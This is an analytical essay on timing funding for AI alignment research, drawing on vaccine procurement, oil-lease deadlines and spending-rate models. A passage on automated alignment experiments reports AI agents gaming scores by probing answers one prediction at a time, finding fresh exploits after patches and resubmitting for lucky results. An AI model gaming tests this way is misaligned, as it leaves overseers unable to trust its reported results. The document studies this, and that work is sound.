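In return, the country had two authorized vaccines in December 2020, each about 95 percent effective in trials. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* finds that COVID-19 vaccines went to regulators with larger datasets than most vaccines do, so the haste did not weaken the evidence of effectiveness. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, put the pandemic's losses in the trillions of dollars, so saving even a little time was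 worth far more than a few billion spent on vaccines that failed. They argue that profit alone would not have led drug companies to build capacity fast enough. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, conclude that buyers who want vaccines sooner should pay for factories directly and accept most of the risk of failure, while still rewarding speed.

The program fell short of its promises on the number of doses. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By the end of January 2021, companies had released about 64 million doses. GAO found shortages of factories, trained workers and materials, and staff at one plant waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Starting manufacturing early probably exposed these shortages sooner, but it did not remove them.

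Nobody can say exactly how many months Warp Speed saved, because there was no similar country without it to compare with. Pfizer, which made one of the first two vaccines with BioNTech, only sold doses to the program and received no federal money for development. All six groups also benefited from years of earlier work on their technologies. Disbrow's six to eight months is an official's estimate of one delay that the program avoided.

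Alignment funders would find parts of this hard to copy. A vaccine trial has a fairly clear pass mark, and a successful vaccine will need a factory, whereas the next stage of an alignment project may depend on what the first one discovers. The closest equivalent to building a factory early is probably for an AI company to prepare to use a method while researchers are still testing it, for example by assigning engineers and leaving room in a training schedule. Fast decisions are easier to copy. According to *Maintaining Warp Speed*, the people in charge of each product could quickly release the money it needed to move to the next stage. A research funder could give one grant officer the same authority.

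### Wells that companies drilled to keep their leases

A first stage may also be worth funding because it keeps a later opportunity open. American oil and gas leases are an unusually well-documented example. A company that completes a producing well before its lease runs out keeps the lease for as long as production continues and can drill more wells there whenever it likes.

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana where most leases gave companies three years to drill. State rules there group leases into units of about a square mile, and one well anywhere in a unit preserves all its current leases. The paper compares the date of the first well in each of 1,226 units with the date the unit's first lease would expire. Drilling rose sharply in the months just before expiry. Where companies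 could pay to extend a lease by two years, the first spike was smaller and a larger one followed two years later, which is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the rush. Gas prices peaked in early 2008, but drilling peaked about two years later, when many leases were running out.

Many of these wells made little money. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated the profit on the first well in 73 units. The well earned $1.18 million on average when no leases in the unit were about to expire, but $0.24 million when leases on more than a tenth of the leased land were, and 37 percent of the wells in this second group lost money. These were complete, working wells that the companies had apparently drilled early to keep the right to drill others.

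To find out whether deadlines do more good than harm, the researchers built a model in which a company decides each quarter whether to drill. The company considers the gas price, the cost of renting a rig, the quality of the site and the amount of land whose leases are about to expire. Each unit has room for three wells, and the value of the first includes the chance to drill the others later. The researchers fitted the model to 241 units and simulated different leases.

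Royalties are central because they lead the company to hold out for higher prices than would be best for it and the landowner together. The landowner typically receives 25 percent of the revenue but pays none of the drilling costs. The company also uses less water to fracture the rock, and gets less gas. The table shows the combined value of a lease to everyone involved, in millions of dollars.

| Lease terms | Average over all sites | Site of average quality |
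|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 5.63 | 2.60 |
| 25 percent royalty only | 4.66 | 1.71 |
| Five-year deadline only | 5.49 | 2.14 |
| Royalty and deadline | 4.73 | 1.76 |

Across all sites, the royalty destroys about $0.98 million of value, and the deadline restores 7.3 percent of it. The deadline restores so little because it speeds up only the first well and doesn't change the shortage of water. When Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated a field more like conventional oil and gas, with one well per unit and no effect from water, the deadline restored 42.6 percent.

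Without a royalty or some other cause of delay, a deadline only does harm. On a site of average quality, it raises the chance of drilling within five years from 30 percent, the best rate for that site, to 90 percent. A funder whose committees are habitually slow might gain from a rule that forces a decision within a month, but the same rule could push a prompt funder into making bad grants.

The benefit also depends on what happens after the deadline. When a lease expires, the gas is still in the ground and another company can drill for it. The 1.76 in the table includes the value of that later drilling. Without it, the figure would be 0.76, far below the 1.71 for a lease with no deadline. Alignment research that comes too late for transformative AI has no later value in the running example, so the small benefit of a lease deadline doesn't carry over to it.

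A small early grant that keeps a team together is like an unprofitable well, in that it can make sense even if it produces no results. In the running example, waiting a year at a hazard rate of 0.2 is worth 68.6, but only if the researchers are still available. If they disperse and nobody can replace them, waiting is worth nothing. A grant of 2 that only kept the team in place would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the team by three percentage points.

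But the same 2 could pay for the first year of research, which would keep the team together and show whether the direction is good. Funding that year is worth 83.2, compared with 66.6 for paying the team to stay while waiting. Paying people to remain available makes sense only when they can't start yet, perhaps because they need access to a model that a developer has not released. The risk of losing the team is another reason to avoid a pause between stages. If a six-month review carries a 10 percent chance that the team breaks up for good, the value of staging falls from 75.1 to 67.4, which is less than the value of waiting a year with the team intact.

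A grant secures much less than a well, which gives a company a legal right that can last for decades. Researchers can resign during a grant and will probably leave when it ends. The three-point calculation also applies only to teams that would otherwise leave the field or do much less useful work, since little is lost if another funder hires a team for similar work.

Companies may also have paid for options they didn't need. Among the Haynesville units with any drilling, 74 percent had only one well, and many still had only one in March 2017, years after the rush. *The Economics of Time-Limited Development Options*, by Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, reports that owners in Louisiana have gone to court over the rules on units, and that owners in other states are adding clauses to stop companies from holding large areas with a single well. A funder that makes many small grants to keep teams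 available could similarly leave capable people waiting for a second payment that never comes. It can limit this by setting a date for each grant by which it will either fund the research or tell the team to look elsewhere.

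## What improves while a funder waits

A year from now, researchers will be able to experiment on models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones, and AI systems will be able to do more of the research. The calculations so far leave out both improvements and count only what the funder learns by waiting. Both may come fastest just before transformative AI arrives, so they are the best reason to defer research even when timelines are short.

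### Experiments on later models

An alignment method has to work on the models that developers eventually build, but researchers can test it only on the models they have now, and results don't always carry over. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried a training method that had worked well on small models on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had applied the method badly, but they also thought that some approaches that failed on small models might work on more capable ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that their methods for reducing faults such as deception and flattery still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, though even those were small by commercial standards.

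A modest improvement can offset the loss from waiting. With a hazard rate of 0.2, starting the running example now is worth 77.8 and waiting a year is worth 68.6. The two are equal if work that starts a year later is more relevant to the final models and this raises the value of success by 13 percent. The required increase is about 5 percent at a hazard rate of 0.1 and 30 percent at 0.5.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that it was quite plausible that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He argued that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. In his example, someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would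 have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

Ord was thinking about decades, and the expert surveys he cited put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold improvement spread evenly over 30 years is only about 8 percent a year, which would justify waiting at a hazard rate of 0.1 but not at 0.2. But the improvement is probably uneven. A funder who waited a year in 2014 learned little about the systems that people worry about now, while one who waits during the last year before transformative AI might learn a great deal.

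Ord also gave reasons to do some work early. Correcting a bad course helps more the sooner it happens. Training people or improving an organization gives lasting benefits, and recruiting people or investing money increases the resources available later. Some research also has to go through many stages one after another, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He therefore recommended building up general resources first and leaving most specific research for later, except for research that shows whether a risk is real or attracts other researchers to work on it.

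His argument is stronger for choosing what people should work on than for leaving them idle, because researchers' working hours, unlike a funder's money, can't be saved for next year. A team that starts now can also switch to newer models as they come out. In the two-stage version of the running example, the first year costs 2. If newer models make that year's experiments useless, the funder has lost the 2, but the team is no further behind than one that starts a year later. The loss is larger if the researchers had something better to do, or if the early work makes them reluctant to change their approach.

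Some evidence may be easier to get now than later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. More capable models may do neither. Experiments on them would then study a more relevant kind of system, but the results would be harder to interpret.

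### Work for the case in which AI comes early

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive weakens Ord's conclusion, as Cotton-Barratt argued in response in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Only the few people working on the problem now can help if AI comes early, so each additional person makes more difference than if it comes late, when many others will have had time to contribute. Nearsightedness also matters less if AI comes early, because a threat that arrives soon will probably look more like what researchers can already see.

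Cotton-Barratt compared extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with extra work aimed at the 50 years after that. The ratio of their values is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total effort made by the time a solution is needed. The effort ratio is inverted because additional work matters less when more has already been done. Between five and eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. Their median answers give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work on the early case was worth over three times as much even though that case was much less likely.

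The individual answers varied so widely that the result could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 150. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the late case was about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case was clearly more important. But his early case ran to 2035, and many forecasters now consider that case the likely one.

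### Waiting for evidence about a risk

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defers some of its safety research. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Developers can release most technologies gradually and fix problems as they appear, but this doesn't work for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable. However, research on dangers that nobody has observed may lead to safeguards that turn out to be useless or impossible to build.

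One compromise is to work now on risks from capabilities that researchers can already foresee, such as deception by systems somewhat more capable than people, and to defer the rest until they know more about how the capabilities will arise. The deferred risks include goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons and learns during use, risks from systems that edit their own internal parameters, and most of the new risks that superintelligence would bring. Evidence may eventually show that some of these worries were unfounded, which would save the cost of working on them.

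This plan depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They assume that AI's general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. They can tolerate some sudden improvements, provided that three conditions hold:

- A model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
- Surprises are rare enough that developers can afford to deal with each one.
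- A sudden improvement affects a narrow skill, so that weakness in other skills still limits what the model can do.

The evidence for the assumption is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used smaller models to predict larger models' average scores across many tasks. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct on one task, and these involved roughly ten times as much computing power. They concede that a new way of using a model could suddenly make it more capable after its release, when many people already have access to it.

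If the assumption is wrong, a dangerous capability could appear before anyone has started researching how to control it. Shah and colleagues say that developers would then need much wider safety margins, and that adequate protection would cost too much if progress were unpredictable enough. Emergency efforts might handle occasional surprises but not frequent ones.

For a funder to safely defer research on a risk, the warning must also come before the danger by at least the time the research takes. If the research takes three years and the first clear evidence comes one year before the danger, smooth progress doesn't help. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is continuous relative to computing power and research effort, but expressly not relative to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress that once took three years might take six months, and no measurement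 would show a jump. They propose having AI do more of the safety research as well.

Evidence about when transformative AI will arrive may also come too late. In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that people will probably stay uncertain about the date until it is so close that they have time only for hasty responses. He still thinks some projects that take years are worthwhile, because transformative AI may well take longer to arrive than people fear.

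### How much faster research has to become

If AI speeds up research enough, a funder can start later and still finish on time. Suppose the funder in the running example waits a year. To finish on the original date, the team has to do three years of work in two, so research must become 1.5 times as fast. In general, if the work takes L years at today's speed and the funder waits W years, the required speed-up is

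L / (L − W).

| Work at today's speed | Speed-up needed after a one-year wait |
|---|---|
| 1 year | No speed-up is enough |
| 18 months | 3 |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 1.25 |

If the deadline is later than the original finish date, the team needs a smaller speed-up. With three and a half years left, a speed-up of 1.2 is enough for the team to finish on time even if the funder waits a year to learn whether the direction is good. Waiting is then worth 156 instead of nothing.

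Astronomers worked out a similar problem for computers in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take N months on today's machine then finishes

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months from now if the researcher waits *s* months before buying a computer. A calculation that takes less than 26 months should start at once. For one that takes 40 months, a researcher could spend 25 months at the beach and still finish at the same time. The best wait is about 11 months, which brings the finish forward by about three.

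These astronomers buy one computer and keep it for the whole calculation, but a research team that starts now can adopt better AI tools next year. Suppose research becomes 1.5 times as fast after a year and the hazard rate is 0.2.

| Plan | Time until results | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep working at today's speed | 3 years | 77.8 |
| Wait a year, then work 1.5 times as fast | 3 years | 84.5 |
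| Start now, work 1.5 times as fast after a year | 2 years 4 months | 90.3 |

At the break-even speed-up of 1.5, waiting therefore no longer delays the original plan, but a team that started at once and adopted better tools as they arrived would still finish eight months earlier. This head start shrinks as the speed-up grows, because faster tools can repeat a year of today's work in less time. At this hazard rate, waiting becomes better than a full start once research is about 3.4 times as fast. For waiting to be better than staging the work without a pause, as in the two-stage example, the speed-up has to reach about 19, because staging already avoids most of the loss from a bad direction.

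### Measurements of AI's share in research

There is some evidence on whether research can speed up this much in a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. People can write much more code and run many more experiments without research as a whole speeding up by the same amount.

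A team that starts today already has today's tools, so a project that starts later can catch up only if research speeds up further during the wait. The AI Futures Project estimated in November that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If alignment research now benefits equally, its speed-up would have to rise to a factor of about 2.6 within a year for a three-year project to make up for a one-year delay.

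AI has improved much faster than that on narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

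Progress in judgment was slower. Anthropic chose 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful line of investigation and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researchers' choices. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean the model had better judgment than the researchers overall.

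In one of two experiments that tested AI systems on alignment research, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Unlike the researchers, the agents could invent methods. Giving each agent a different starting direction made the group faster and more successful.

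The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. After the researchers patched the test, the agents found new ways to cheat.

Chen and colleagues studied ten measurable alignment failures. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods and try them on a small model. The methods also had to preserve the model's general abilities. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent's work cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher's.

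Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, some of which must have scored well by luck. Still, the methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen. The team caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

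In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The trial measured only those ten failures, but in it an AI system did useful alignment work on a model slightly more capable than itself.

### Steps that do not speed up

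These experiments had short feedback loops. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them.

Hiring and adoption take up one of the three years in the running example. If AI speeds up only the experiments, they must run twice as fast to make up for a one-year wait, rather than the 1.5 times that would be enough if all the work sped up. If half of the experimental time goes to long training runs that nobody can shorten, speeding up the rest cannot make up the lost year. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck as AI writes code faster than people can check it.

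### Research that people can't check

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think the main difficulty is checking the work, even if AI systems don't deliberately sabotage it. Some research tasks have no clear measure of success, and people make systematic mistakes when they judge them. For example, someone has to decide what an experiment on a deliberately flawed model implies about a much more capable one. If people train AI systems by rewarding research that looks good to them, the remaining errors will be ones people tend to miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes or use arguments that nobody can follow.

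These errors can add up even if each study is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how the model works, and that assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is about one in five. Copies of the same AI system have the same training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams.

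In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. In alignment, the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model. Suppose AI researchers wrongly approve a bad direction that people would have rejected, and developers who rely on it lose 400, as much as success would have gained. In the running example with no deadline, an error rate of about 2.4 percent would then cancel the gain from waiting.

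This objection hardly applies to the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, because tests measured those failures directly. But they say their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. The evidence on creating the tests is less encouraging. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal when research agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Current agents also could not reliably find where a piece of work exploited flaws in its scoring. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human idea did not help their agents, but those agents already had a score to improve.

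### AI researchers may come too late

The same systems that speed up alignment research will also speed up the development of more capable AI. Suppose both become *k* times as fast after a year. Three years of alignment work then take 3/*k* years, but the yearly hazard rate rises from λ to *k*λ. For a funder who waits, the chance of finishing in time is

e^(−λ) × e^(−kλ × 3/k) = e^(−4λ).

The *k* cancels out, so the chance is the same as if AI had not sped up anything. The values of starting now and of waiting don't change either. AI labor therefore helps a waiting funder only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the arrival of transformative AI.

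Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate alignment and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve writing code, building datasets and running experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind, since feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Developers could change the balance by giving alignment researchers more computing power or by slowing other work, but a funder usually can't make them.

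Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If he is right, the AI systems that are most productive at research could arrive when very little time remains. They might still be able to finish research that takes them days, but hiring, long experiments and human review would use up much of the remaining time.

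### What to postpone and what to prepare

The case for waiting is strongest for research with a clear score, short experiments and results that depend on the details of a particular model, such as adjusting a training method to reduce flattery. If AI agents can do such work in days, it can start close to the deadline and still be useful. Work done on today's models may also have to be repeated on later ones. Developers still need some of it now for models already in use.

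The same argument makes it urgent to prepare the problems that AI researchers will work on. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't cheat. Chen and colleagues found that gains from improving a model on only one test did not carry over to others, so a single good test is not enough. For problems that nobody can score yet, someone has to state precisely what would count as a solution.

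Funders also need to pay for people who can judge the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents solved research problems that the agents have not seen, and measuring how well different teams of people and AI reach the known answers. They also propose planting errors in a collection of papers to see whether reviewers find them. These studies can begin with current systems, and would give the people running them experience that is hard to gain in the last few months before transformative AI arrives.

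Work on making the first AI researchers trustworthy can't wait until those AIs can do it themselves. Shah and colleagues hope that each generation of aligned systems will help align the next, but this works only if the first generation is honestly trying to help. Monitoring might stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster but still not make it do good research. Shah and colleagues also support some slower research that could provide stronger safety if there is time for it. That research also has to start early if it depends on many successive steps.

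A funder could save some money to pay for AI labor later, and might earn a return on it in the meantime. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why such spending could be valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. Its value depends on how much preparation has already been done. Suppose AI can eventually finish the running example in six months, but only after people have spent a year writing the tests. If the hazard rate has reached 1 by then, a funder with the tests ready has a 61 percent chance of getting a good direction finished in time, compared with 22 percent for a funder who has only the money.

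## Models of how fast to spend before AI arrives

Money that a funder saves can earn a return, but it buys no alignment research if transformative AI arrives before the money is spent. Several people have modeled what share of its money a funder should spend each year, given a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Gan asks a similar question about an AI company's computing power.

### Enough research before AI arrives

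In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens models all AI safety donors as a single donor with a fixed amount of starting capital. Each decade, the donor decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The donor doesn't know when AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the donor has funded enough research by the time AI arrives, humanity survives and the remaining money can go to other good things, but if not, everyone dies.

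Let p(t) be the probability that AI arrives in decade t, R(t) the total spent on research by then, M(t) the capital left over, and X the unknown amount of research needed. The donors choose their spending to maximize

the sum over all t of p(t) × P(X ≤ R(t)) × ln M(t).

Spending raises the chance that R reaches X, while saving raises M. The arrival date and X both follow log-normal distributions, so each is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

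In Dickens's model, if the median arrival date for AI is ten years away, the donors should spend 5 percent of their capital a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent a year if AI still hasn't arrived. If the median is around 2050, the spending rate peaks at 3 percent. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. These results support the intuition Dickens set out to check, that shorter timelines call for faster spending.

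Even so, 5 percent a year seems low for donors who think AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years. The rate is low because the model places a high value on leftover money. If the donors have 1,000 units left, doubling that amount raises its logarithm from 6.9 to 7.6, so they would accept a 9 percent lower chance of human survival in exchange. Few people who worry about extinction would make that trade. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent much faster, sometimes everything at once. Dickens changed this because donors with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on research. One reader objected that the new version allows other spending only after AI arrives. Dickens agreed that this was unrealistic but said it made the model solvable.

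Another commenter thought that the field was short of people, not money, and asked how that would change the result. Dickens first replied that nobody can save labor for later, then agreed that recruiting and training people resembles investing. In a labor version of the model, if the field has 1 percent of the labor it needs, recruiting earns 20 percent a year, and the median arrival date is 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050, and about 30 percent of each decade's labor should go to research after that. There would then be a 50 percent chance of AI arriving before anyone had done any research, which is a good reason to distrust the 20 percent figure. Dickens wasn't sure that the labor version was right either.

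### What saved money earns

In a later and simpler model, *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, Dickens asks how quickly to give away a personal charitable fund. Early gifts can have compounding effects, and later gifts benefit from better information. Unsure which matters more, Dickens would give the same amount every year until AI arrives. That means 20 percent a year if AI is five years away and 10 percent if it is ten years away. With even odds on the two dates, Dickens would give 15 percent a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five. In general, the gift in year T, as a share of starting wealth, is

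the sum over all t ≥ T of p(t)/t.

With a median of seven years, this comes to about 20 percent in the first year and less in each later year. The rate is much higher than in Dickens's earlier model, mainly because money left over when AI arrives has no value in the newer model.

The formula ignores investment returns. One commenter thought this was a serious omission, because funds that bet on AI might return 50 to 100 percent a year. The commenter estimated that AI and its suppliers make up about 3 percent of the world's capital, so investors could earn 30 times their money in a decade if that share grew to nearly all of it. Dickens, who usually assumes a return of 5 percent after inflation, replied that a few years of very high returns are poor evidence about the next few. Shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterward, and successful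 funds have tended to fall back to average.

A standard model of saving shows how much depends on this dispute. Suppose AI arrives at a constant hazard rate λ, money earns a return r, and spending x in a year produces x^η units of research, where η is less than 1 because returns diminish. Research counts if the funder pays for it before AI arrives, and leftover money is worthless. Each year the funder should spend the following share of its remaining capital:

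(λ − η × r) / (1 − η).

The next table uses η = 0.3, which means that doubling a year's spending produces 23 percent more research.

| Hazard rate per year | 5 percent return | 20 percent return | 50 percent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 percent | Save everything | Save everything |
| 0.1 | 12 percent | 6 percent | Save everything |
| 0.3 | 41 percent | 34 percent | 21 percent |
| 0.6 | 84 percent | 77 percent | 64 percent |

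"Save everything" means that another year of growth always outweighs the risk of waiting, so the funder never starts spending. No real investment grows that fast forever, so a funder in one of those cells should work out when the high returns will end. The dispute matters a lot to funders who expect AI in a decade or more, but much less to those who expect it within two years. Very high returns on AI investments are also most likely if AI advances quickly, which would leave less time to spend them.

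Investment returns hardly affect when to make a single valuable grant. In the running example, with a hazard rate of 0.2, starting now is worth 9.2 more than waiting a year. The grant is 10, so the money would have to earn about 92 percent in that year to make up the difference.

### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. It can buy research, or it can buy influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. With the authors' best guesses filled in, money M, research R and influence I change each year by

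M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25 × I.

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly amounts spent on research and influence. The return r starts at 20 percent, because donors' wealth had been growing that fast, and falls toward 8.5 percent. Research loses 3 percent of its relevance each year, while influence loses half its strength in less than three years. Existing influence makes more influence cheaper, but competition makes it more expensive. The factor c(t), which measures this competition, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

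Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, in a way that makes it hard to do without either. If AI arrives at time t, it goes well with probability

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀))).

This curve is S-shaped, so more preparedness helps little when the funder is far from ready, a lot in the middle, and little again when success is almost certain. S₀ sets the middle of the curve and *l* sets its steepness. The funder maximizes the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2 percent a year for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant.

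The table gives the best average spending rate between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year.

| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (easy) | 25 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 percent (medium) | 30 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| 4 percent (hard) | 35 percent | 8 percent | 5 to 6.5 percent |

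Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3 percent, which is below every figure in the table. If alignment is harder, the best spending rate is higher when AI is likely to come soon and lower when AI is likely to come late. If AI comes late, savings probably have time to grow large enough to fund solving a hard problem.

The best plan improves the chance of success by less than the differences between spending rates suggest. Compared with spending 4 percent of capital every year forever, it raises the discounted chance of success by 12 to 39 percent if the median date for AI's arrival is 2030, by 6 to 18 percent if it is 2040, and by 2 to 12 percent if it is 2050. These are relative gains, so a 39 percent gain would turn a 20 percent chance into about 28 percent. Compared with spending only what the money earns, the best plan usually gains 5 to 15 percent. The gains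 are modest partly because research spending has diminishing returns. A funder that raises research spending from 2 to 14 percent of its capital gets only about 1.8 times as much research that year.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are rough guesses, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each but sometimes no more. In a later simulation, Cook varied nearly all of them at random. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterward. These results support spending faster than donors did in 2022, but they give much less support to a rate of 35 percent.

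One reader thought that lowering the bar for grants so far would be a terrible idea, so the model must be wrong somewhere. The reader argued that funders might already be paying for every worthwhile project, and that a reputation for extravagance could do harm. The reply was that the model assumes gradually diminishing returns, whereas the reader expected the extra grants to be almost worthless or even harmful. Either could be right, and the equations don't show which. Cook and Corlouer say that funders lacked both people to vet proposals and projects that could absorb much more money. They expected both shortages to ease, which favors building that capacity before spending at the highest rates.

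A second critic, who had modeled spending as a game among several funders, questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond, and may reach a different answer. Cook thought one funder was a fair approximation because most donors in the field share the same goal. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of research that others pay for, especially if AI is decades away. If others will pay for most of the research, the timing of the funder's own spending hardly matters.

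### When saving for a later arrival wins

Because of the S-shaped curve, saving can make sense even when AI will probably arrive soon. Suppose a funder has 10 units of money, which will double if it waits, but there is a 60 percent chance that AI arrives before it can spend the savings. The chance of success is 50 percent if the funder has paid for enough research by the time AI arrives, and 5 percent otherwise. If enough research costs 10, spending now gives a 50 percent chance of success, and saving gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 percent. If it costs 20, spending now gives only 5 percent, while saving still gives 23. In that case the funder should save, because spending 10 now would do little to help even if AI arrived early.

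Cook and Corlouer found a case like this with a 2030 median, but only with an unusual combination of inputs. They assumed that the chance of success was only 0.1 percent if AI arrived immediately, but would rise steeply after a few decades of work. They also assumed that the risk of other catastrophes was low, at 0.5 percent a year, and that research could largely replace influence. Saving is much less attractive if influence is essential and quickly becomes more expensive.

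Cook and Corlouer also found the opposite case, in which a funder should spend quickly even though the median arrival date for AI is 2050. This happens when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades fast or will soon cost much more. Because funders can act on this finding only if they do so early, Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to investigate it.

### A warning before AI arrives

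Some funders hope for clear evidence that AI is about to arrive, after which they could spend what they have saved. Cook and Corlouer call such evidence a fire alarm. If funders can spend 10 percent of their money during a six-month warning, the discounted chance of success rises by 36 percent compared with no warning. If they can spend 20 percent over a year, it rises by 56 percent.

When Cook and Corlouer added such a warning to their model, the best rate of spending beforehand rose, even though a warning might seem like a reason to save. They speculate that a warning works like a larger starting fortune, which also leads the funder to spend faster because it brings the steep part of the S-curve within reach. Their assumptions suggest another reason. They think only a few people inside the leading company will be able to do useful research during a warning, so ten times as much money then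 buys only about 12 percent more research. Research done beforehand makes that late work more productive, so it is better to have spent the money already.

The later simulation supports this second explanation. In that simulation, money was as productive during the warning as before, and Cook expected that removing the warning would raise the best early spending rate. So whether a funder should save for a warning depends on what the funder could buy once the warning came. The running example takes three years, so the funder could not buy it then.

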